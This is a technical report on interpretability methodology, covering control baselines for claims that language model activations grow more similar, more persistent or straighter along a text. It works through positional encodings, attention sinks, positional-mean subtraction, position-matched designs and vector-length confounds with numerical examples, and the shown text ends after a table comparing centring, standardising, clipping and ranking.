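# Control baselines for claims about temporal patterns in language model activations

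## What it means to follow activations along a text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do so, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece. Researchers study these activations to learn what information the network holds about the text. Some follow them from one piece to the next, much as neuroscientists follow a brain recording through time. These researchers have reported that activations grow more alike as a text goes on, that parts of them persist, and that they trace straighter paths.

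A control baseline repeats the same measurement where the proposed cause of the pattern is absent. To test whether activations grow more similar because the model has picked up what a story is about, a researcher could repeat the measurement on a text with no story. Baselines matter because a language model can produce smooth, orderly curves along a text for reasons unrelated to what the text means.

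### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token's position is its index in the input, counted from the start. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the same for every occurrence of the token, though some models add a second vector that depends on position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, with 26 in Google's small Gemma 2 2B and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3.

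Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. In this report, "activation" means the residual stream for one token at one layer, unless stated otherwise. It is a single vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest.

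Much of the arithmetic inside a layer handles each token separately. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens, and Elhage and colleagues break it into steps. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the token at position t, a head gives every available token s a weight A(t, s), and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a matrix, takes the weighted average, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds it to the residual stream at t. In a model that works from left to right, the weights on later tokens are always zero, which is called causal attention. For example, position 40 can draw only on positions 1 to 40. Position 1 can draw only on itself, so its activation depends only on the first token, however many layers the model has, as Cagnetta and Acevedo note in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026).

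Each token in a text has exactly one more token before it than the previous token had. In an ordinary text, researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of more context from the effect of a later position, which causes much of the trouble with claims about temporal patterns.

### How alike are two activations?

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

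cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Making b ten times longer does not change the similarity, because the length cancels.

Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on the number of entries in the vectors. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that random vectors with d entries have cosines of order 1/√d. The model they trained has activations with 768 entries, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Real activations are not random vectors, though, and a similarity of 0.5 between two of them may be quite ordinary.

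To follow similarity along a text, researchers fix a lag, the number of tokens between the two positions, and compare each activation with the one that many tokens earlier. Autocorrelation also compares a sequence with itself at a given lag, but it subtracts the mean first. For activations x(t) with mean m, the autocorrelation at lag k is

c(k) = average of (x(t) − m) · (x(t − k) − m), divided by the average of |x(t) − m|²

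Subtracting the mean can reverse the conclusion. Suppose four successive activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1). Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, which suggests they are nearly identical. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the autocorrelation is −1 at lag 1, the lowest possible value, and +1 at lag 2. Both measures are correct. They differ because the cosine mostly reflects the 10 that all four vectors share, which is removed before the autocorrelation is computed, leaving only what changes.

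Published work does not distinguish autocorrelation from cosine similarity. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) plots cosine similarity under the name "autocorrelation", at lags of 5 to 20 tokens and with no mean subtracted. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract the average activation at each position over many texts, rather than the average over all positions of one text. These differences matter when comparing the two papers' curves.

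A sequence is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. The similarity between two activations then depends only on the lag between them, so activations 20 tokens apart are, on average, as similar around position 40 as around position 400.

### Four claims and a puzzle

The simplest claim about activations along a text is that those a fixed distance apart become more similar as context builds up, which would mean the activations are not stationary.

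Other researchers look at features instead of whole activations. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They then count how many tokens in a row a feature stays active, which is called its persistence. A feature active from position 12 through 17 has a persistence of 6. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that deeper layers tend to have more persistent features, and that layers with more persistence also have stronger autocorrelations.

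Lubana and colleagues found that the dimension of activations grows with position. They take the activation at the same position in many texts, scale each to length 1, and compute the squared cosine similarity for every pair of texts. They estimate the number of directions the activations occupy as one divided by the average of these values, so an average of 0.01 gives 100 dimensions and an average of 0.005 gives 200. A growing dimension therefore means that activations from different texts become less alike at later positions, which is compatible with rising similarity within each text. Because they don't subtract the mean first, an offset common to all texts lowers the estimate, and the estimate would rise if that offset shrank.

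The last kind of claim concerns the path that activations trace from token to token. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2 models, this path straightens with more context in ordinary prose and in random walks over a grid of words, but only inconsistently in prompts made of question-and-answer examples. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, 2026) reports that how sharply the path bends over recent context correlates with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

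A fictitious result shows what is hard about all of these. A researcher runs a set of texts through a language model, picks a layer and compares activations at a lag of 20. At position 40 the average cosine similarity with position 20 is 0.71. At position 400 the average similarity with position 380 is 0.97. As angles, that is a fall from about 45 degrees to about 14. The tempting interpretation is that the model has settled into a stable representation of what the text is about. It may be right, but it has competition:

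- By position 400 the text has established a topic, and the activations may carry that content from token to token, which is the interpretation the researcher hopes for.
- The model also holds information about position itself, and this information may differ less between positions 380 and 400 than between positions 20 and 40.
- Common tokens such as "the" or the comma start from the same embedding every time they occur, so a sample with more of them at late positions would look more alike there.
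- Activations may grow longer along a direction that all tokens share, and this pushes the cosine towards 1 even though length as such cancels.
- Attention averages over earlier tokens in any transformer because of its architecture, and a network that has learned nothing does it too.
- Neighbouring tokens are so alike that thousands of them may be worth only a few dozen independent samples, in which case the rise could be luck.

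Several of these can hold at once. The worry is a practical one, because a transformer with random weights can produce both numbers.

### What a baseline can rule out

Before language models existed, physicists developed much of the logic of such comparisons for irregular measurements such as heartbeats and brain waves. They used surrogate data, which is artificial data made from the real data to preserve some statistics and destroy others. Schreiber and Schmitz's *Surrogate time series* gives a toy example in which the surrogate is a random shuffle of the measurements, which keeps every value but destroys the order. If the real series has clearly different correlations over time from the shuffled copies, the values were not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The test shows nothing more than that, and for most time series nobody believed the values were independent anyway.

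Another example from Schreiber and Schmitz is a series with sudden bursts, like those a large group of neurons might produce by occasionally firing in step. They make a surrogate that keeps the distribution of values and the autocorrelation but is otherwise as random as possible, and it has the same kind of bursts. The series came from a simple process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, and a distorted measurement then cubes the result. A plain shuffle destroys the correlation between neighbouring values, so it would have differed clearly from the series, and a researcher who used only the shuffle could have reported synchronised neurons.

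A baseline can rule out only explanations that rely entirely on the properties it preserves. If such an explanation were complete, the pattern would also appear in the baseline, so its absence there shows that the explanation is incomplete. The comparison can't rule out explanations that rely on properties the baseline destroys, or distinguish between them. If the pattern appears in the baseline at full strength, the preserved properties are enough to produce it, and the data provide no reason to look for a more interesting cause.

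It is hard to choose which properties of the data a control should preserve. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, a neuroscience paper, deals with a closely related problem, which is whether a pattern of brain activity stays similar over time. Such similarity can arise because the activity is confined to a few dimensions, which leaves it little room to change, or because it is smooth and so cannot change fast. Shuffling across time points keeps the dimensionality but loses the smoothness, and shuffling across task conditions does the reverse. Neither shuffle can rule out that the two properties together produce the similarity, so the researchers wanted surrogate data with both.

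### From "differs from the baseline" to "caused by context"

A comparison with a baseline has to test the pattern that the claim is about. Suppose a study claims that similarity rises along a text, and finds that it rises from 0.50 to 0.80 along real texts and from 0.45 to 0.75 along the baseline. With enough texts, the gap of 0.05 is statistically significant at every position, but similarity rises by 0.30 in both cases. The study should therefore compare the change between positions, because a test of whether the two curves differ anywhere would detect the constant gap even though the rise is the same.

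Even when the right quantity differs, the reason may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Schreiber and Schmitz take a series from a simple linear process and give it one large kick near the end. They then test for nonlinear dynamics by comparing the series with surrogates that have the same values and the same frequency content. The test is positive at the 99 per cent level, although the process is linear, because the kick made the series non-stationary and the surrogates are stationary by construction. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls this the nonstationarity trap. *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* explains that the usual null hypothesis (the account that a test tries to reject) is that the process is linear, random, Gaussian and stationary, so a violation of any one of these conditions can be enough for a rejection.

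Activations are very prone to this problem. Every text has a first token, and the number of earlier tokens grows from there, so there is little reason to expect activations to be stationary. Lubana and colleagues found that dimension grows along real texts and stays almost flat in a stationary surrogate, which shows that something changes with position. They interpret the growth as later activations containing more concepts. This is plausible, but the comparison with the surrogate does not rule out more mundane explanations involving other things that change with position.

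The same step occurs in the work on straightening. Hosseini and colleagues ran 600 passages of prose through Gemma 2 27B, then shuffled the tokens within each passage and ran them again. The straightening diminished, and they concluded that it is "not an artifact of the architecture" and reflects the construction of predictable sequences. The first conclusion is partly right. Both runs used the same network, so an effect that the architecture has on every input alike cannot explain the difference. But a network with random weights might also respond differently to ordered and shuffled text, since shuffling changes which tokens are adjacent, and only testing such a network would settle this. The second conclusion has less support, because shuffling removes grammar, familiar word pairs and topic development along with predictability, and the difference between the runs does not show which of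 these matters.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, treats measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about as a distinct kind of failure. It recommends comparison with randomised networks and calls passing that test "a low bar". It also lists other baselines that address different questions, such as networks with only one block of layers reset or copies saved partway through training.

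To show that context causes a temporal pattern, a researcher has to change the context and hold everything else fixed. They could run the same passage through the same trained network twice, once after a text on the same subject and once after an unrelated text of equal length, so that the passage occupies the same positions both times. The two preceding texts should also contain equally many of the passage's words, because a text on the same subject will usually contain more of them.

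## Position effects and position-matched comparisons

A language model's activations carry information about a token's position as well as its identity, and this alone could make activations at a fixed lag grow more similar along a text. Researchers can remove this effect by estimating the average activation at each position and subtracting it, or by holding the position fixed and changing the text that comes before. How well either method works depends on how position information enters the activations.

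### Position embeddings, rotary encodings and the causal mask

OpenAI's GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer, so the word "the" enters that layer with a different vector at position 5 than at position 500. Later layers add more positional information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines what five attention heads add to the residual stream at each position in a model with such position vectors. Ten directions capture 99.8 per cent of the variance of the position vectors, but only 0.2 to 18.8 per cent of the heads' positional variance lies in those directions. Removing the heads' positional output while leaving the original vectors in place raised the model's prediction loss 38 times as much as control ablations did. Subtracting the position embedding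 from an activation would therefore not remove the effect of position.

Most open models now use rotary encodings, which add nothing to the residual stream. Attention scores a pair of tokens by computing a query vector q from the later one and a key vector k from the earlier one, and taking their dot product. A rotary encoding first rotates pairs of entries in each vector by angles proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same extra angle would leave the dot product unchanged, so for given q and k the score depends only on the distance between positions m and n:

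(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · (R(n − m)k)

Here R(m) is the rotation for position m. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, explain why such a model can still tell position 50 from position 100. Attention turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all available tokens, and at position t that sum has t terms. If all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/t, which falls by a third between positions 2 and 3 but by only about 0.25% between positions 400 and 401. The residual stream also contributes, because later layers compute their queries and keys from anything position-dependent that an early layer has written to it.

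Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect by predicting attention from the distance between tokens, then adding the tokens' absolute positions and recording how much more variance the prediction explained. For the most affected heads in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, the gain was 0.05, 0.11 and 0.24 respectively. Most of it came from the first 25 positions. In Llama, the average gain was as large for random tokens as for natural text, so the effect does not require meaningful context. A rise in similarity that ends within the first few dozen tokens is therefore especially suspect.

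Activations in causal transformers carry position information even without positional encodings. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) reports that practitioners knew this before large language models, although nobody had formally published the explanation. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small transformers without encodings on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They compared each token's activation with those of two earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one was more similar. This happened about half the time for the embeddings, as expected by chance, and 80 to 95 per cent of the time after one layer. Untrained networks gave similar results.

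The similarity between activations 20 tokens apart will tend to rise along a text on any subject, because attention averages over the tokens so far and the two positions share a growing proportion of them. Half of the tokens available at position 40 are also available at position 20, compared with 95 per cent for positions 400 and 380. This overlap does not fully encode position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only the causal mask could learn a preference for the start of a sequence from their training data, but not for the end, while models with position encodings learned both.

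### Why the first token is atypical

Llama and Mistral put the same special token in front of every text. This first token can attend only to itself, so its activation in each model is the same for every text.

Later tokens also give the first token a large share of their attention, so researchers call it an attention sink. The sink can depend on the token itself or on its position, and this varies by model. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the special starting token eight places to the right, the strongest sink moved with it in both Llama and Mistral, though Llama kept a weaker one at the start. When they replaced the special token in Llama with an uncommon token, the sink almost disappeared. Qwen 2.5 has no special starting token and uses whichever token comes first as the sink. In GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to the position vector for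 position 1, after the first layer has transformed it.

The first token can influence the entire text through the attention sink. In Llama, the heads that attend most to the first token wrote similar vectors around position 64 in different texts, with an average cosine of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the heads that attend to it least. Qwen, where the first token differs between texts, showed no such gap (0.40 compared with 0.49). If the first token adds a constant vector throughout each text, and that vector differs between texts, the result could look just like a lasting topic. Starting every text with the same token prevents this.

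Researchers often leave the first token out of their measurements, partly because its activation vector can be many times longer than those of other tokens. Leaving it out does not remove its influence on the tokens that attend to it. Cagnetta and Acevedo keep the first token but do not interpret the drop in their curves at the longest lags, where the earlier token in each pair is the first one.

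### Splitting an activation into position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, introduced a simple way to separate the two, in work first posted in 2023. They run many texts of equal length through a model and write the activation of text c at position t as a sum of four vectors:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + r(c, t)

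- μ, the global mean, is the average activation over all texts and positions.
- pos(t), the positional offset, is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ.
- ctx(c), the context offset, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ.
- r(c, t), the remainder, is whatever is left.

The positional mean is then μ + pos(t), and the sequence mean is μ + ctx(c). An invented example with two texts, three positions and a single entry of the activation shows the arithmetic:

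| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean | Context offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | +1 |
| Text B | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | |
| Positional offset | −3 | 0 | +3 | | |

At position 2, the sum for text A is 6 = 4 + 0 + 1 + 1, so the remainder is 1. The sum for text B is 2 = 4 + 0 − 1 − 1, so the remainder is −1. The sum rises along both texts, mostly because of the positional offsets.

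Song and Zhong found that the positional offsets follow a smooth curve, often a spiral, through roughly ten dimensions. The curve kept its shape when they fed random tokens to the multilingual model BLOOM. The curve's size varies a great deal between models. To measure it, they divided the spread of the positional offsets along their strongest direction by the spread of the full activations (minus μ) along their own strongest direction. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2 but 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encodings. In GPT-2 it stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8 and fell to 0.08 at the last layer. A positional trend could therefore dominate the activations in the middle layers of GPT-2 and be modest in Llama 2.

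They also describe position and context as nearly orthogonal. This holds for GPT-2, where the average cosine between the two kinds of offset was about 0.05, below the 0.1 they give for random vectors. In Llama 2 it was 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the texts. This overlap matters little if a researcher only subtracts the positional mean, but removing the positional directions would also remove some context.

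Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* to study where the offsets come from. They averaged activations at each position across 32,000 texts, in versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with different position encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct means, but by layer 7 all positions did.

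They then removed the positional offsets of the first four tokens from what attention reads there, and compared the resulting positional means beyond position 256 with the originals. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.21, whereas removing the offsets of tokens 32 to 256 left it at 0.9997. The early tokens matter, but the intervention also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.7 to more than 1,000. Removing the whole positional mean, including μ, at the same four tokens did less damage, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 and a perplexity of 17. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pushing the model into a state that does not occur in normal use.

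### Subtracting the positional mean

The procedure is short:

1. Collect texts unrelated to the ones under test, start them all with the same token and cut them to the same length.
2. Run them through the model and average the activations at each position, separately for each layer.
3. Subtract the average for position t from every test activation at position t.
4. Compute the similarities again.

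Subtracting the positional mean can remove a trend due to position alone. Suppose each activation is the sum of a position part and a content part, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The content parts of tokens 20 apart have a dot product of 0.5 throughout the text, so content does not become more stable. The position parts are at right angles for positions 20 and 40, and identical for positions 380 and 400. The cosine between activations therefore rises from (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for the first pair to (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for the second. If the content parts average to zero over many texts, the positional mean equals the position part. Subtracting it leaves the content part, which has a cosine of 0.5 for both pairs.

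Cagnetta and Acevedo did this with 500 samples of equal length in Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia, though they estimated the means on the same samples they tested. In the deepest layers, the autocorrelation reached a plateau that spanned the whole context, because all the tokens of a sample shared an offset. Average differences between positions cannot explain this plateau. However, they compared earlier tokens only with the last token of each sample, so a lag of 20 always meant the same two positions. Their curves therefore cannot show whether similarity at a fixed lag rises along a text, which would require several reference positions.

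Subtracting the positional mean can remove the very effect a researcher is looking for. Context grows with position, so the positional mean includes the average effect of having more context. Suppose one direction in a model's activations represented how much the model had learned about a text, and this amount grew at the same rate in every text. Subtracting the positional mean would remove that signal.

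Subtracting the positional mean can also remove too little. Dong and colleagues show that if attention in the first layer weights all earlier tokens equally, its average output over many texts is the same at every position. Subtracting that average therefore leaves the trend within each text unchanged: outputs at a fixed lag grow more alike at later positions because they are averages over nearly the same tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo found positive autocorrelations in their network before training, even after subtracting the positional means, and attribute them to such averaging.

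Position and context can also interact. In the table, subtracting the positional means leaves 1, 2 and 0 for text A and −1, −2 and 0 for text B. The difference between the texts still depends on position, rising from 2 to 4 and then falling to 0. No single offset per position could remove this dependence, because the texts need different corrections. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible in real models and contains information about individual tokens.

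The number of texts matters as well. Let σ² be the average squared distance between the activations at one position and their true mean. An estimate from N independent texts misses the true mean by a vector with an average squared length of σ²/N. The researcher subtracts the same error from every test text, which makes unrelated texts look alike. Their average cosine at that position is about

(σ²/N) / (σ² + σ²/N) = 1/(N + 1)

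This is 0.1 for 9 texts and 0.002 for 500. Adding more test texts does not help, because they all share the error. Estimating the mean on the test texts themselves instead makes unrelated texts look too different, because each text loses 1/N of its own deviation from the mean. With only two texts, as in the table, what remains of one is exactly the negative of what remains of the other.

### The same passage after different texts

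Running the same passage after different texts, called a position-matched comparison, avoids estimating a mean. It takes six steps:

1. Choose a target passage of, say, 200 tokens.
2. Prepare three preceding texts with exactly the same number of tokens: a related one, such as the preceding part of the same document, an unrelated one from another document, and a scrambled one with the related text's tokens in random order.
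3. Start all three inputs with the same token, and split the passage into tokens separately so that its first word does not merge with the text before it.
4. Run the model and compute similarities between tokens within the passage only.
5. Take the differences between conditions for each passage, and average them over many passages.
6. Repeat with preceding texts of other lengths.

In the example with position and content parts, similarity within the passage would be 0.25 near the start and 0.75 near position 400, whether or not the preceding text was related. Similarity rises by 0.50 in both conditions, with no difference between them at either position. Now suppose a long related text raises the dot product of the content parts from 0.5 to 0.7. Similarity near position 400 becomes (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85 after related text and stays at 0.75 after unrelated text. Related context then accounts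 for 0.10 of the total rise of 0.60, and the other 0.50 also occurs after unrelated text.

If similarity is still 0.85 after the scrambled text, the words of the related text are enough to produce the 0.10 difference. If it falls to 0.75, the difference depends on the order of those words.

This design also controls for the averaging that subtraction misses, because every condition has the same number of earlier tokens. It does not remove the average effect of related context, because the unrelated condition has the same number of tokens on a different subject.

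Ruscio and colleagues ran a minimal version of such an experiment on Qwen 2.5. They used 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the output of attention heads around position 64. In two heads, the identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variance along the output's main direction. These percentages don't measure how large the first token's influence is, because all of the variation had to come from the only token that differed. Measuring that would require comparing this variation with the variation between ordinary texts.

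Similarity may also be lower in the unrelated condition than in the related one because the abrupt change of subject disturbs the activations, not because related context stabilises them. Leaving out the first few dozen tokens of the passage reduces this problem. But the passage also supplies its own context, so the conditions may converge towards its end, and measuring only the last tokens could miss a real effect. Plotting the difference along the passage shows any early disturbance and any later convergence.

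### Long documents and packed documents

Only long documents reach late positions, so the mix of texts being averaged can change along a similarity curve. Suppose a collection has 900 news articles of 300 tokens and 100 contracts of 3,000 tokens. Similarity at a lag of 20 is 0.60 throughout each article and 0.80 throughout each contract. The average is then 0.62 at position 200 and 0.80 at position 2,000, even though similarity does not rise within any text.

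Subtracting positional means can make the problem worse if the researcher estimates them on the same mixture of news articles and contracts. The mean at position 200 comes mostly from news articles, while the mean at position 2,000 comes only from contracts. Subtraction therefore leaves an offset in a contract's activations at position 200 but removes it at position 2,000.

Using only texts that reach the last position of interest, and cutting them all there, ensures that the same texts contribute at every position. The result then applies to long documents, which may differ from short ones in more than length. Content still varies with position, because documents open with titles, summaries and introductions. Starting each sample at a random point in its document removes this dependence on position.

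Position in the input can also be a poor measure of relevant context when a data pipeline packs several short documents into one input. A token at position 500 may be the third token of a new document. If attention can cross the boundary, the earlier documents are unrelated context, and averaging by position mixes tokens that have plenty of relevant context with tokens that have almost none. If the pipeline blocks attention between documents and restarts the position count, the token is at position 3. Researchers therefore need to record both the position in the input and the distance from the start of the document. When attention can cross boundaries, they can then compare tokens at the same input position that follow different amounts of text from their own document.

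## Vector length, shared offsets and dominant coordinates

Similarity along a text can also rise because the activations change in size. Researchers often call this norm growth (a vector's norm is its length), but the term covers different changes. All activations may grow by the same factor, or a component that every token shares may grow while the rest stays the same. A few coordinates (single entries of the vector) may become so large that they outweigh hundreds of others. These changes affect cosine similarity differently and need different remedies.

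### Scaling and shared offsets

Doubling every activation multiplies dot products by four and distances by two but leaves cosines unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found a similar pattern across layers. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and compared the last-token activations. In deeper layers, these activations were longer and further apart, while their average cosine barely changed. The prompts therefore became less alike as measured by distance but more alike as measured by dot product.

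A growing shared component raises the cosine between activations even when their content doesn't change. Suppose each activation has 1,000 coordinates of independent random noise with variance 1, plus one coordinate that equals 30 for every token. The noise represents content, which no two tokens share. The shared coordinate adds 30² = 900 to the dot product of any two activations, while the noise adds about zero. Each activation has a squared length of about 900 + 1,000, so the expected cosine is 900/1,900, or 0.47. If the shared coordinate grows to 60, the expected cosine rises to 3,600/4,600, or 0.78.

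More generally, let s be the length of the shared component and D the average squared length of the part that varies between tokens. Unrelated activations then have a cosine of about

f = s² / (s² + D)

If the cosine between the varying parts is c, the total cosine is f + (1 − f)c. Only c depends on content, but the total also rises with f. A shared component that became 3.6 times longer could produce the first section's fictitious rise from 0.71 to 0.97, even if c were zero throughout.

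The value of f also rises if D shrinks. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) shows that the variance of attention outputs falls as a sequence of independent tokens gets longer, and finds a similar decline in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. In the example, either halving the noise or doubling the shared coordinate raises the cosine from 0.47 to 0.78. But halving the noise shortens the activations from about 44 to 34, while doubling the shared coordinate lengthens them to 68. The length could also stay at 44 if the shared coordinate grew to about 39 and the noise shrank to compensate. A flat curve of length against position therefore does not rule out a growing offset.

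Averaging activations over several tokens before comparing them also reduces D, to D/n for n independent tokens. With the shared coordinate at 30, the expected cosine is 0.90 between averages of ten tokens and 0.99 between averages of 100. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived this relationship and confirmed it on random vectors, without a model. In four code models, they also found that differences in token count alone explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in measured similarity between Python programs and programs in other languages. A running average over all tokens so far would similarly tend to become more stable along any text.

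### How length varies with position

Most models normalise activations before each layer uses them, so activations can grow very long. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a coordinate can therefore become very large without much effect on what the next layer computes.

Shared components grow through the layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* averages each vocabulary token's activations over its occurrences, then averages the results across tokens. The length of the resulting vector rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma 2. In GPT-2, the typical distance between a token's average and this vector falls from 0.8 to 0.3 times the vector's length. By the formula above, f would rise from about 0.6 to 0.9. Single activations vary more than averages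 do, so their cosines would be lower.

Activation vectors that get longer across layers do not necessarily get longer along a text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation length by position in seven models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the activation at the first token of a prompt was often far longer than those at other tokens. In generated text, average length at a given layer was nearly constant across positions for most of the instruction-tuned models. Steady growth in total length is therefore a poor explanation for similarity that keeps rising over text generated by these models, though the shared component could still make up a growing part of a constant length.

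Pooling positions can hide how little vector length varies within particular groups of tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, three quarters of the way through the layers, the standard deviation of length was 7 per cent of the mean for the last tokens of prompts and 11 per cent for generated tokens, but 479 per cent for all prompt tokens pooled together. Length varied much more in Gemma 2 9B, where the standard deviation was 53 per cent of the mean for the last tokens of prompts alone.

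The length of the first token's activation vector depends on the architecture. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium it jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In a version of the model without the normalisation step, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

To find out whether a shared component is growing along a text, researchers need to measure separately, at each position, the length of the positional mean (s) and the mean squared distance of the activations from that mean (D).

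### When a few coordinates decide the cosine

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random token pairs in four early transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.89, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 76 per cent of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent.

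A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine but doesn't determine which pairs are more alike than others. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the largest contributors and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82 per cent after one coordinate was removed and 23 per cent after three were removed. The largest contributor mostly set the average level, while the next two had more influence on which pairs looked similar. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate reduced the figure to 5 per cent. Across the models, one to five coordinates drove the variation in later layers.

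These coordinates also correlated strongly with absolute position and punctuation, so a rise in similarity along a text could come from one coordinate that tracks position, or from a change in how often commas occur. When Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time, the coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. A large change in cosine may therefore reflect little that matters to those predictions. The models they tested are old and small, so the exact numbers don't carry over to current ones, but the calculation takes minutes and works on any model.

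### Measuring similarity between unrelated texts

A cosine is hard to interpret unless we know how similar unrelated activations are in the same model. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine between different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. If these averages come from a shared component, a cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a content similarity of c = (0.85 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.81 in Llama, but only (0.85 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 in Pythia.

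The floor also depends on which vector researchers examine. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The average cosine similarity is 0.9999 between the sentences' final states, but 0.45 between their averaged token outputs.

For claims about position, researchers need a floor at every position. They can estimate it by comparing position t in one text with position t − 20 in another, across many pairs of unrelated texts. Suppose similarity within texts rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the floor rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The content similarity is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5 at the early position and (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.5 at the late one, so the floor accounts for the whole rise. If researchers only subtracted the floor, they would get 0.30 and then 0.20, and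 would wrongly conclude that content became less stable.

The spread of these mismatched comparisons matters as well as their average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases where one layer's update to the residual stream points against the previous layer's. To choose a cutoff, it compares updates from adjacent layers on different tokens, which have a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Random vectors of the same dimension (4,096) would have a standard deviation of only 0.016, so a cutoff based on them would have counted many chance alignments as real.

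### Centring, standardising, clipping and ranking

How well a remedy works depends on the form of the problem. The table shows the expected cosine in three invented cases, each with 1,000 coordinates of unit-variance noise and no shared content. In the first, one extra coordinate equals 60 for every token. In the second, all tokens share an offset of the same total length, spread across the coordinates as +1.9 in half of them and −1.9 in the other half. In the third, one extra coordinate is +60 for half the tokens and −60 for the rest, and the table gives the cosine for pairs of tokens with the same sign.

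| Treatment | One constant coordinate | Offset in all coordinates | One switching coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Centring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Standardising | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clipping | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Ranking | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

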